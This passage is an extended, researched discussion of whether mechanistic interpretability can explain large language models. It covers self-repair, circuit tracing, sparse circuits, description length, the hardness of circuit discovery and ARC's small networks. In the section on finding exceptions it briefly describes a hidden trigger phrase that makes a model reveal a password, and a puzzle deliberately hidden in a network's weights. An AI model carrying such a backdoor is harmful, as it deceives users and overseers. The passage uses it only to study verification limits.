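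Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs on ordinary text when a single head is ablated. They defined self-repair as the actual change in the right word's score minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it varied so much from word to word that no simple rule described it. Sometimes later components overcorrected, and the model did better without the head.

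Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a source that researchers often ignore. Before a transformer calculates its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, and everything left in the stream counts for more. In Rushing and Nanda's formula, with S for the original divisor and S′ for the divisor after the ablation,

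change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. More than half of the head's contribution has been "repaired", although no other head or neuron has changed its output.

This part of self-repair follows from arithmetic, and researchers can calculate it exactly. Rushing and Nanda traced another part to small sets of neurons that normally erase what earlier components wrote. Those sets differ from prompt to prompt, which makes them harder to summarise. So far, the evidence favours Bechtel's picture of an integrated system, whose parts do different things but constantly adjust to one another. It fits less well with a machine made of independent parts, or with a system in which every part does everything.

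*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found similar adjustments without any ablation. In five of the seven model families it studied, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer added to the residual stream. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, which means that the second cancels about a fifth of the first if both are equally large. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

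Patrawala and colleagues found no sign of this pattern early in one model's training, but it had appeared by the 21% mark. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the following layers remove the unsuitable ones. If so, an SAE trained on one layer's output might find a feature that the next layer is about to remove, and a researcher who put that feature in a circuit diagram would overstate its role.

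### The multiple-choice circuit in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on GPT-2 small would work on Chinchilla, which is about 600 times as large and has 80 layers of 64 attention heads each. The model had to answer multiple-choice questions with A, B, C or D. Chinchilla chose the right letter 68% of the time, while a version with 7 billion weights did little better than guessing.

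The methods did scale in one respect. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP added directly to the correct letter's score, and found that 45 of the more than 5,000 components supplied 80% of the positive contributions. When they inserted these 45 components' outputs from one question while Chinchilla was answering another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the first question.

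The 45 components carry out the last stage of the process, in which Chinchilla turns an answer into a letter. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately did not study how it arrives at the answer. The most interesting group, the "correct letter" heads, attend to the label of the right option and copy it. To select a label, each head compares two lists of 128 numbers. Lieberum and colleagues could compress each list to three numbers without making the head any worse at its task. They guessed that the three numbers encode an item's position in a list, such as "second item".

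They then tested this guess by changing the format. Changing the punctuation between the options made no significant difference, and neither did removing the introductory sentence. With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three numbers recovered only a third to a half of the performance they should have. The numbers therefore seem to encode partly a position in any list and partly something specific to A, B, C and D. Chinchilla did badly with the labels 1 to 4, so that test is weak evidence for or against the explanation.

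Hendrycks and Hiscott can fairly cite the random-letter result. Lieberum and colleagues had described what the components represent as "the Nth item in a list", but the network was doing something messier that only partly matched this description. They conclude that features can be messy even in a simple task. But the study doesn't show that circuits become impossible to find in large models, because they found the components successfully and only had trouble describing what the components represent.

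### Several circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a network may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different subsets of this network reproduced its behaviour without error, and a single subset often had several valid interpretations.

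An even smaller, invented network shows how this can happen. Its first neuron adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. Its second neuron is 1 if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The output is the first value minus twice the second, and any positive output counts as true. One researcher might read the first neuron as "at least one input is on" and conclude that the network computes "at least one, but not both". Another might notice that the first neuron's value is 1 exactly when the answer is true, and conclude that this neuron solves the problem and the rest of the network only passes on the result. Both accounts fit all four possible inputs.

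Here an intervention can show which researcher is right. Setting the first neuron to 2 and the second to 0 gives an output of 2. The first researcher expects "true" and the second expects "false", so the first is right. But Méloux and colleagues found that interventions don't always decide between rival accounts. They also looked for algorithms whose intermediate values responded to interventions exactly as the network's did. They found more than one, and a single algorithm could match several places in the network.

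Williams and colleagues' comparison with biology doesn't fully answer this. A description of an animal's cells and a description of its organs can both be true because they describe different levels. But the explanations Méloux and colleagues chose describe the same behaviour at the same level and give conflicting accounts of the steps in between.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a network's one true algorithm, but it only partly supports the critics' case. In step 2, they argue that complex systems don't divide into understandable parts, whereas these networks could be divided in too many ways. The networks are also tiny. In a large model, an explanation has to hold for far more inputs, which might rule out most of the rival explanations, although there are also many more components to build them from. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could either accept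 any explanation that supports prediction or control, even if it isn't unique, or adopt stricter criteria.

### Circuit tracing

Anthropic's circuit tracing, published in 2025, avoids some of these difficulties by studying a more readable copy of the network. Ameisen and colleagues describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. It works roughly as follows:

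1. Researchers train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. It reads the residual stream at each layer, represents it as a few active features, and uses those features to imitate the outputs of the MLPs in that layer and all later ones.
2. They run the original model on one prompt and record where its attention heads attended.
3. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, keep the attention fixed as recorded, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's imitation is inexact. On this prompt, the copy now gives the same output as the original.
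4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the output. This gives a graph, from which they remove the less important features and connections.
5. They label the remaining features, group similar ones together, and test the resulting story by changing features in the original model.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One layer may have a feature for Jordan and another a feature for sport, and together they may activate a later feature for a discussion of basketball. A graph can show this chain directly, even when each feature is spread over thousands of neurons.

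Suppose an MLP contributes 10 to some score, and the transcoder's features account for 8. The error term supplies the remaining 2, which makes the copy exact on this prompt, but the term has no label and nothing in the graph explains where it came from. Much of the copy's accuracy may therefore come from unexplained corrections, even when it matches the original perfectly.

Fixing the attention also leaves out why heads attend where they do. In the Petra Novak example, a graph could show that information from the position of "Novak" raised the score of that name, but it would not explain why the induction head attended to that position, which is the most interesting part of the circuit.

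Lindsey and colleagues reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues list the complexity of the graphs among the method's limitations. A quarter is still considerable for a model in commercial use, and none of the earlier circuits came from such a model. The failures on the remaining prompts could be due to the transcoder, the fixed attention, or a computation that is too complex to summarise. The critics' argument depends on the last explanation, but the success rate doesn't show how many of the failures it accounts for.

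Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest one reason why transcoders might do better than SAEs. If one layer adds a feature and the next removes it, a transcoder that spans both layers can represent what remains, though this advantage is so far theoretical.

### Networks trained to have small circuits

In November 2025, OpenAI researchers instead trained new transformers while forcing almost all of the weights to zero, so that each neuron was connected to only a few others. Because so few connections were allowed, a slight improvement in prediction was no longer enough to justify one.

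In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, who worked on the project, compares the results with the circuit for choosing names. That circuit has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and doesn't explain the MLPs. The sparse models' circuits for behaviours of roughly similar complexity need only about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao writes that a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

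These circuits also passed a stricter test than the one Wang and colleagues used. They replaced the outputs of ablated heads with averages over sentences built from the same template. This removes information about which names occur but keeps whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The OpenAI researchers averaged over all kinds of text, which removes the shared information too, so the circuit has to supply it.

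A model with sparser weights tends to predict text less well. Gao accepts that the approach cannot itself scale to the most advanced models. He also says that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. A circuit in a newly trained sparse model also does not explain how any existing model does the same task. Gao guesses that researchers could extend the method to existing models, for instance by linking a sparse model's internal representations to those of an ordinary one on a narrow range of inputs.

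Even so, the small circuits weaken a strong form of the critics' argument, that predicting text requires dense, inseparable connections. If it did, nobody could have trained a network that does parts of the task with half a dozen components. At least some of the entanglement in ordinary networks must come from how people train them. Researchers don't yet know whether a model as capable as today's best could work without that entanglement.

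According to Gao, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests of explanations that researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. One commenter doubts that better methods will be enough. The commenter argues that to be certain of any answer about a model, one would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it. The backup name movers were a hidden structure of this kind, and the commenter cites self-repair as a reason they became less optimistic.

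### Agents and longer outputs

Most of these circuits explain the choice of a single next word. People increasingly use language models as agents, which take many actions in a row and respond to the results. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied an agent that browses live websites. At each step, the agent has to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. The model behind it, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, made up 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, for example by typing into a search box that wasn't on the list.

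Aghzal and colleagues looked for the attention heads and MLPs responsible for the agent's invented actions. Their best intervention amplified all the heads in one layer and weakened the MLPs in three layers. It corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Disturbing single components could make the agent produce an invalid action, but that action tended to be gibberish, unlike the plausible inventions they wanted to explain.

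The usual methods for finding circuits also depend on pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, such as two sentences that differ only in a name. Aghzal and colleagues could not find such pairs among real browsing sessions, which differ in everything from the task to the page. When they made pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action, the agent invented an action in only 38% of cases, and the two sessions soon had little in common. The input was also redundant. In half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element before, so it could recover the right choice from its own history when Aghzal and colleagues scrambled the list.

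Methods that didn't require a circuit did better. A linear probe could predict invented actions before the agent had written anything. Given one invented and one valid action, it would rank them correctly about 80% of the time. Pushing the model's activations along a direction found by a similar probe corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. But when Aghzal and colleagues presented the same list of actions in a different format, pushing along that direction had much less effect. The direction depended on the format, much as Chinchilla's correct-letter heads depended partly on the letters A, B, C and D.

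This is one failure in one fairly small model, and Aghzal and colleagues mostly adjusted whole heads and MLPs. They did not try circuit tracing or weight decomposition, either of which might find structure that spans those components. They note that researchers have begun to develop methods for answers many words long, but that there are still few methods for failures that build up over many actions.

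## How long a faithful explanation must be

The critics raise two obstacles in step 3 of their argument, entanglement and size. Superposition and self-repair mainly concern entanglement. Size matters because even if researchers found every circuit in a large model, someone would still have to read the explanation. Part of the argument about size is simple arithmetic.

### A terabyte and a paragraph

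In their article for AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott reason roughly as follows:

1. An advanced model's distinct capabilities lie in its weights, which fill a file of terabytes.
2. People can only work with a short explanation, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. That means less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph.
3. If so short an explanation existed, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller and more efficient, and nobody would have needed such a complex system.
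4. Shortening an explanation means losing edge cases, and risks often arise in edge cases.

To support premise 3, they quote a 2018 interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton was discussing a network that detects pedestrians in images. If there were simple rules for this, he said, "it would have been a solved problem ages ago".

A terabyte is a billion times as large as a kilobyte. The table shows how this difference affects reading time, assuming six bytes per English word and 250 words per minute without a break.

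| Length of the account | Number of words | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Kilobyte | 170 | 40 seconds |
| Megabyte | 170,000 | 11 hours |
| Gigabyte | 170 million | 15 months |
| Terabyte | 170 billion | 1,270 years |

Nobody will read an explanation as long as the weights. But premise 2 sets a very low limit, though only as an ideal. People say that engineers understand airliners, even though no engineer keeps an airliner's documentation in short-term memory. If the limit were a gigabyte, the explanation would only have to be a thousand times shorter than the weights, and fifty people could divide it up and read it in a month at eight hours a day. They might still not understand the model, since each of them would have read only a fiftieth of the explanation.

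### Measuring an explanation in bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it. Suppose a program gives the plurals of 1,000 English nouns, and spelling out each plural takes 40 bits. Describing the program with a complete list of plurals takes 40,000 bits. Now suppose the rule "add an s" takes 200 bits to state and is right for 950 of the nouns. Each of the 50 exceptions takes 10 bits to identify the noun and 40 to spell its plural, so the exceptions take 2,500 bits and the whole description takes 2,700.

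Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, apply the same sum to neural networks:

L(behaviour) = L(explanation) + L(behaviour, given the explanation)

L stands for description length. The first term on the right is the explanation's complexity, like the 200 bits for the rule. The second measures how faithful the explanation is by counting the bits needed to correct it, like the 2,500 bits for the exceptions.

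The example gives premise 4 some support. Only 5% of the nouns are exceptions, but they take up 93% of the description, so anyone who wants a much shorter description will be tempted to drop them. Even with every exception included, though, the description is about fifteen times shorter than the complete list.

How long an explanation must be also depends on what it is supposed to explain. People in this debate often move between four targets:

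| What someone wants to explain | What the account must contain for the plurals | Length in bits |
|---|---|---|
| One output, such as "mice" | One exception | 50 |
| One behaviour, forming regular plurals | The rule | 200 |
| Average performance | The rule, and how many nouns it gets right | 210 |
| Every possible input | The rule and all the exceptions | 2,700 |

Most circuits that researchers have found explain one behaviour, and circuit tracing explains one output at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare the paragraph with everything in the weights, the target in the last row. Their arithmetic is strongest for that target and has much less bearing on the other three.

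### Large files with short explanations

Modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, shows that a network with many weights can have a short explanation. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Neel Nanda and others examined a one-layer transformer that had learned to add on a "clock" with 113 hours, and found that it represented numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. They add up to 420 degrees, or one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. The network can get the cosine of the combined angle from the separate angles by school trigonometry:

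cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

It then scores each possible answer c to the sum a + b with a few waves of different frequencies:

score of c = cos(w₁(a + b − c)) + cos(w₂(a + b − c)) + …

Every cosine reaches its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. A wave that went round the 113 hours only once would give the neighbouring answer 0.998, almost the same value, while one that goes round 40 times gives it −0.61. Adding several waves therefore makes the right answer stand out.

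This explanation fits on half a page, although the transformer has over 200,000 weights. An explanation never has to be longer than the file containing the weights, and it can be much shorter. But mathematicians already had a short rule for modular addition, while nobody has one for tasks like recognising pedestrians or continuing an arbitrary text, which are the kind Hinton's remark is about.

Premise 3 also needs more support, because a short description of a network isn't necessarily an efficient model of it. A program that learns a board game by playing against itself needs no training data, so it might take up 100 kilobytes while the network it produces takes up 100 megabytes. Anyone who runs the program with the same random seed, on a computer that repeats its calculations exactly, will get the same weights. The program is therefore a complete description of the network, a thousand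 times shorter than the weights. But it doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the network, and it explains almost nothing about how the network plays. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly amend the premise to cover only explanations that a person can use, but brevity alone would then not be enough.

Weights also contain redundancy. Lieberum and colleagues could replace 128 numbers with three in Chinchilla's correct-letter heads without hurting the heads' performance on their task, and engineers often round weights from 16 bits to 4 with little loss. Such savings reduce the maximum length of an explanation, but only by factors of four or forty, far less than a factor of a billion.

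A more important way to shorten an explanation is to rely on what the reader already knows. "The model spells French correctly" is a short statement for someone with a French dictionary, but a program that spelled French correctly would need to contain the dictionary. So a model that can be explained briefly to people need not be small, because the reader already has part of the information. This only works where the model has learned roughly what people know. If it spells French by some method of its own, the sentence describes its outputs but not its method.

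Facts are a similar case. A million facts at 100 bits each would fill 12.5 megabytes, far too much for a paragraph. But one mechanism might retrieve them all, and a person would need the full list only to predict every answer, not to understand how retrieval works. The distinction between facts and mechanisms isn't always clear, though. If OthelloGPT really is a large "bag of heuristics", each of its many small rules is partly a mechanism and partly a stored special case.

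### Short for whom?

Gauderis and colleagues try to define "the shortest faithful explanation" precisely enough for a computer to search for it. They describe a network as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, and the explanation of each box must let someone reconstruct what the box does, within a chosen tolerance. Calling a box "a mathematical function" is true but fails this test. They then fix the required faithfulness and look for the least complex explanation that meets it, instead of trading accuracy for brevity.

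Nobody can directly measure how complex an explanation is for a person, so they use a quantity that can only overestimate it:

complexity ≤ bits for the wiring + bits for the boxes + bits for interpreting the boxes

The first two terms depend only on the network and how someone divides it, while the third depends on the reader and can rise as the others fall. Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits to describe and 200 to interpret. A new division that takes 600 bits to describe and 500 to interpret shortens the explanation from 1,200 bits to 1,100. If that division took 700 bits to interpret instead, the explanation would grow to 1,300.

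Making the boxes smaller also has a drawback, because it adds wiring. Gauderis and colleagues argue that the wiring stays manageable. They cite a theorem that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into simple steps that each depend on a few variables, and that the number of steps grows only polynomially, not exponentially, with the size of the problem. This is weak reassurance, since the multiplications and additions that a language model performs are already simple steps of this kind. Researchers seek an explanation because there are so many of them.

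They state the assumption that would make the search worthwhile, a conjecture from earlier philosophical work that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a suitably intelligent system. They call it the weak principle of explanatory optimism, and their proofs don't rely on it. If it is false for some network, attempts to find a shorter and more readable division of that network should fail, so the critics' claim would at least be testable. They also note that standard measures of complexity assume a reader with unlimited computing capacity, which people don't have. For example, the weights follow exactly from the board-game program, but no human reader could work them out.

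An explanation that is faithful within the chosen tolerance can still be wrong about edge cases. Gauderis and colleagues let the user measure faithfulness over whichever inputs matter for the purpose. Someone who measures it on ordinary text may get a short explanation that is wrong about rare text, and the score will not show the error.

### Finding the exceptions

A dangerous exception can add just a few words to an explanation of a model, for example "if the text contains this phrase, reveal the password." For safety, the difficulty of finding such an entry in the long tail of exceptions may therefore matter more than the tail's length.

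Suppose a network has 100 yes-or-no inputs and outputs "no" on every combination tried so far. There are about 10³⁰ combinations, so it is hopeless to try them all to find out whether any produces a "yes". Computer scientists know of no method that answers this kind of question quickly for every possible network, and most think none exists, because someone could build almost any logical puzzle into the weights. Whether any input makes a language model do something harmful is a question of the same form.

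Searching for circuits is similarly difficult. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved that many versions of the search problem are intractable for multi-layer perceptrons. Some are intractable even to approximate, though some more modest versions can be solved efficiently.

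These results come closer than any others in the debate to a proof of impossibility, but they concern the worst case. They mean that any method will be slow on some networks, which may be very different from trained networks. Finding the shortest route through many cities is also hard in the worst case, yet delivery companies still plan good routes. A circuit that is hard to find could also still be short and easy to understand.

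There is some reason to expect trained networks to be easier to explain than the worst case. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, so it is unlikely to produce a puzzle that gives no reward until it is fully solved, like Simon's safe without the clicks. But a person could deliberately put such a puzzle into a network to hide something, and then the worst case would be relevant. People are still looking for methods with guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for instance, cites the hardness results and concerns automated circuit discovery "with provable guarantees".

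### Explanations as proofs

An explanation could be useful by making a proof shorter. Gross and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using one-layer transformers without MLPs. Each transformer read a few numbers and had to output the largest, and the researchers wanted to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The obvious way is to run the model on every input and count the right answers, but even four numbers between 0 and 63 give 16.8 million possible inputs.

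A researcher who understands the model can do less work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its attention head always gives at least 90% of its weight to the largest number. Copying that number with full weight would put the right answer at least 10 points ahead of every other, and copying the remaining numbers with full weight would cost at most 20 points. With a weight of w on the largest number, the right answer's lead is then at least

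10w − 20(1 − w)

For w = 0.9 this is 9 − 2 = 7. The lead is always positive, so the model is always right, and the researcher can prove this without running the model on 16.8 million inputs. If the researcher could only show that the weight is at least 60%, the formula would give 6 − 8 = −2, which would not prove that the model is always right, although it might be.

Gross and colleagues wrote several proofs that relied on different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that more understanding makes shorter proofs possible, and that an explanation's faithfulness can be graded by how close the proven accuracy comes to the real accuracy. A wrong explanation is less likely to pass this test than to pass as a plausible story about a feature, because a mistaken account of the head would usually give a proven accuracy far from the real one, or no proof.

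The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors." An explanation leaves small errors, and if these have no pattern, a proof has to assume they all add up in the worst direction. With 100 errors of 0.1 each, the worst total is 10, enough to erase a lead of 7. If their signs were random, the typical total would be √100 × 0.1 = 1, too small to erase that lead. Bushnaq and colleagues found the same gap between the effects of random and deliberately chosen errors when they decomposed a language model.

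Gross and colleagues also could not do much to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies, and they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs. They suggest giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating typical behavior instead.

### ARC's tiny networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, defines an explanation of a network as an estimate of this kind, specifically an estimate of the network's loss (the error that training reduced) made by reasoning from its weights. In January 2026 it published *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. In practice ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss. Testing a network on examples doesn't count as explaining it,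 because testing measures how often the network succeeds without using anything about how it works.

The practical one of ARC's two tests compares an estimate made from a network's weights with random sampling. If a network is right 95% of the time, 10,000 random test cases will typically give its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate from the weights should be as accurate for the same amount of computing.

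The stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much luck the explanation leaves unexplained. A yes-or-no check with an even chance of coming out right adds one bit, and a coincidence with a 1 in 2,048 chance adds 11. The selection done by training can also be measured in bits. If only one in a million random settings of the weights would do as well as the trained network, training contributed about 20 bits of selection. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the selection contributed by training.

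The smallest example that ARC describes in detail has 10 weights and two neurons, and reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller, so the network only has to tell which is smaller, and it fails about once in 13,000 tries. Its neurons, like the one described at the start, turn negative totals into zero. As long as the same neurons stay above zero, the output is therefore a fixed weighted sum of the inputs. The possible pairs of inputs fall into six regions, with a different weighted sum in each, and ARC checked them one by one:

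- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether four of them were larger or smaller than 1, cost 14 bits.
- In four of the regions, ARC only had to check which input had the larger multiplier, at one bit each.
- In the other two, the multipliers had to be equal to within about 1 part in 2,048, which cost 11 bits each.

That comes to 40 bits, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the selection by training. The network would take up 320 bits if stored at 32 bits per weight. The analysis also showed how to hand-build a similar network that never fails, so in this case a short explanation led to a better model, much as premise 3 would predict.

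The next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every region would now take too many bits, so ARC used approximate symmetries to treat several regions at once. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and believes it "more-or-less" understands the network. No explanation of a larger model in the collection has met that standard.

The network that ARC could not fully explain has 432 weights and 16 neurons, reads ten numbers, and is right 95.3% of the time. Parts of it are clear. One neuron approximately stores the largest number before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest number exceeded it. If the list begins 3, 5, they hold 3 and 2. Three more neurons follow a similar pattern, and some of them store the maximum with one of the earlier numbers left out. This is useful because when the largest number is left out,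 the maximum of the rest is the second-largest.

But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and ARC could not match them to steps in an algorithm. Its approximations also got worse as it moved to more complicated neurons. For this one network, ARC would consider an estimate as good as sampling "a major research breakthrough".

Readers soon attempted the challenge in the comments on LessWrong. One found a simple formula that closely reproduced the activity of four neurons, using the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest had appeared. The reader could only partly explain how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons. Martin Keane found that the network's internal state follows a spiral over time, and that the angle along the spiral indicates a position in the list, with a smaller correction that depends on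 whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Asked whether this could become an estimate of the network's accuracy, Keane replied, "I'm getting close indeed!" Keane planned to work out from the weights which neurons are active at each step, since the steps then combine into a single linear calculation. These readers had learned a lot about how the network works but still hadn't met ARC's standard.

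ARC argues that language models can easily do these tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to understand the small networks. It adds that researchers have put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, compared with partly understanding very complex ones. It lists the work on modular addition among earlier attempts at full understanding.

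These results are some of the best evidence for the critics' pessimism about complete understanding, because the obstacle is entanglement rather than size. All 432 weights fit on a page, and researchers can check every one.

Two things weaken the comparison with large models. ARC's standard is stricter than what most people mean by understanding, and few engineers could calculate a machine's failure rate from its drawings alone. The small networks may also be unusually dense for their size. ARC used its partial understanding to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but this cleaner solution needed 22 neurons and 726 weights, while the trained network had only 16 neurons and 432 weights. The more readable network is the larger one, which counts against the idea that a simpler account must go with a smaller model. This is consistent with OpenAI's work on sparse transformers,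 where researchers gave up some efficiency and got circuits that people could read.

### Consulting the explanation a piece at a time

The commenter on Leo Gao's post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who doubted that better methods would be enough also raised the objection from size. The commenter wrote that the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail, so "a human can't contain all of it". The commenter was considering a person who could answer any question about a system without delegating to another system, such as an AI assistant.

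A natural reply is that nobody needs to hold the whole explanation in mind, since people use encyclopaedias and legal codes by looking up the page they need. The commenter anticipates this and returns to the point that hidden structure could overturn any answer. In the plurals example, explaining why the program gives "cats" requires knowing both the rule and that "cat" isn't among the exceptions. That is quick to check in an alphabetical list, but a neural network has no index, so an exception could be anywhere.

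Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether there might be good explanations for every small region of the possible inputs but none for all of them together. In a sense ARC's smallest network is like this, since it has six regions and a simple formula for each. Any network built only from such neurons also has a formula for each region, because once someone knows which neurons are active for an input, the whole calculation reduces to a weighted sum. A single output can therefore always be explained in principle, though a weighted sum of thousands of inputs may not be enlightening. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a list of every region's formula would soon be longer than the weights.

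A useful reference work would need entries that each cover many regions and a way to tell which entries apply. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues partly meets this need, since a reader could consult only the few pieces that matter for a particular prediction. Ignoring the other pieces would nearly always be safe, but the damaging combinations among them are the kind of hidden structure the commenter had in mind.

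The commenter adds that anyone who settles for answers that are well supported but not certain might as well call the work pragmatic interpretability. That level of certainty is enough for a user who wants to know why a model gave one ordinary answer, but ruling out a rare and dangerous behaviour takes more.

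## Prediction, chaos and the comparison with weather

A system can be unpredictable even when people understand it completely, so unpredictability alone doesn't rule out reverse engineering. But ruling out a rare behaviour does require predicting what a network will do on inputs that nobody has tried. Some critics think this is hopeless because complex systems are unpredictable, and their usual example is the weather.

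### Understood but unpredictable

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a very simplified model of a fluid heated from below. It has three variables:

change in x per unit of time = 10(y − x)

change in y per unit of time = x(28 − z) − y

change in z per unit of time = xy − (8/3)z

Here x is the speed at which the fluid turns over, y is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and z measures how far the temperature departs from an even gradient between bottom and top. Nothing in the model is hidden, and every term has a physical meaning. But two runs that start from almost the same values soon diverge. Because of this sensitivity, which mathematicians call chaos, anyone who measures the starting point with a tiny error can forecast only a short way ahead.

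A system with a single variable can be chaotic. One example starts with a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4x(1 − x). A forecaster might measure the starting value as 0.300000 when it is really 0.300001.

| Step | Forecast | True value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
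| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The error doubles at each step on average, so it grows about a million-fold in twenty steps. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately would add only about ten steps of useful prediction.

This rule has an exact solution. If the starting value is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ). The forecaster can jump straight to step 20, but the forecast is just as bad, because doubling the angle twenty times also multiplies its error by about a million. The solution can still be used to predict that, from almost any starting value, x will be below 0.25 in a third of all steps in the long run.

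The pressure of a gas is likewise easy to calculate, but *Prediction* (2010) describes how each molecule follows a chaotic path that becomes unpredictable after a few collisions.

Whether a system is predictable and whether it divides into parts are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | Divides into nearly separate parts | Does not divide this way |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable far ahead | The four temperatures with weak links between the pairs | The same temperatures with strong links |
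| Unpredictable far ahead | Two copies of the rule 4x(1 − x), run side by side | Lorenz's three equations |

To support step 2 of their argument, critics need evidence that networks belong in the right-hand column. Showing that a network is chaotic would only place it in the bottom row. People understand Lorenz's three equations well even though they have to be solved together, which is also a reason not to rely too heavily on separability.

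### What forecasters calculate

Hendrycks and Hiscott correctly say in AI Frontiers that meteorologists don't trace every molecule, but meteorologists don't look only for large-scale patterns either. In a conventional forecast, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes. In the best global models, these are about 10 kilometres wide and stacked in a hundred or more layers, which makes roughly half a billion boxes, compared with about 10⁴⁴ molecules. Each box has an average temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, and the computer uses the laws of physics to calculate how these change.

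Suppose a weather model divides the air into boxes 10 kilometres wide, and wind blows into one box at 36 kilometres an hour from a neighbouring box that is 2 degrees colder. In ten minutes the air moves 6 kilometres, or 60% of the box's width, so the temperature in the box falls by about 1.2 degrees. Other equations describe how air speeds up towards low pressure and cools as it rises. A forecaster can therefore explain a cold morning by tracing causes from box to box.

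Many clouds are smaller than a grid box in a weather model, so forecasters use approximate rules for their average effect. They deal with chaos by running the model dozens of times from slightly different starting points. If it rains on Thursday in 40 of 50 runs, they can forecast an 80% chance of rain that day.

Weather models are mechanistic explanations at a chosen level, with boxes of air as the parts. Interpretability researchers try to do something similar. A commenter on Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* points out that these researchers mostly study features, which are at a higher level than single neurons.

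### Looking for a network's grid

The comparison is more useful to the critics if one asks what in a neural network would correspond to the grid and equations of a weather model. Researchers have exact equations for single neurons and attention heads, so these equations correspond to the laws for molecules. A grid might consist of the features in a dictionary, or of the pieces into which Bushnaq and colleagues divided a model's weights. The equations would then have to describe how these larger units affect one another.

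Two facts make this much easier for air than for neural networks. Air obeys the same equations everywhere, so physicists only had to find them once, whereas training sets every weight in a network separately. Air also acts locally. In a few minutes, wind can carry heat into a grid box only from nearby boxes, while a component in a transformer can read what any earlier component wrote to the residual stream.

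Circuit tracing gives something like equations between features, but they hold for only one prompt, as if forecasters had to derive new equations for each day's weather. Its error terms also only record what the features missed on that prompt, whereas forecasters' rules for clouds apply to tomorrow's weather too. So weather shows that people can understand a huge system through mechanisms at a higher level, but not that every huge system has such a level.

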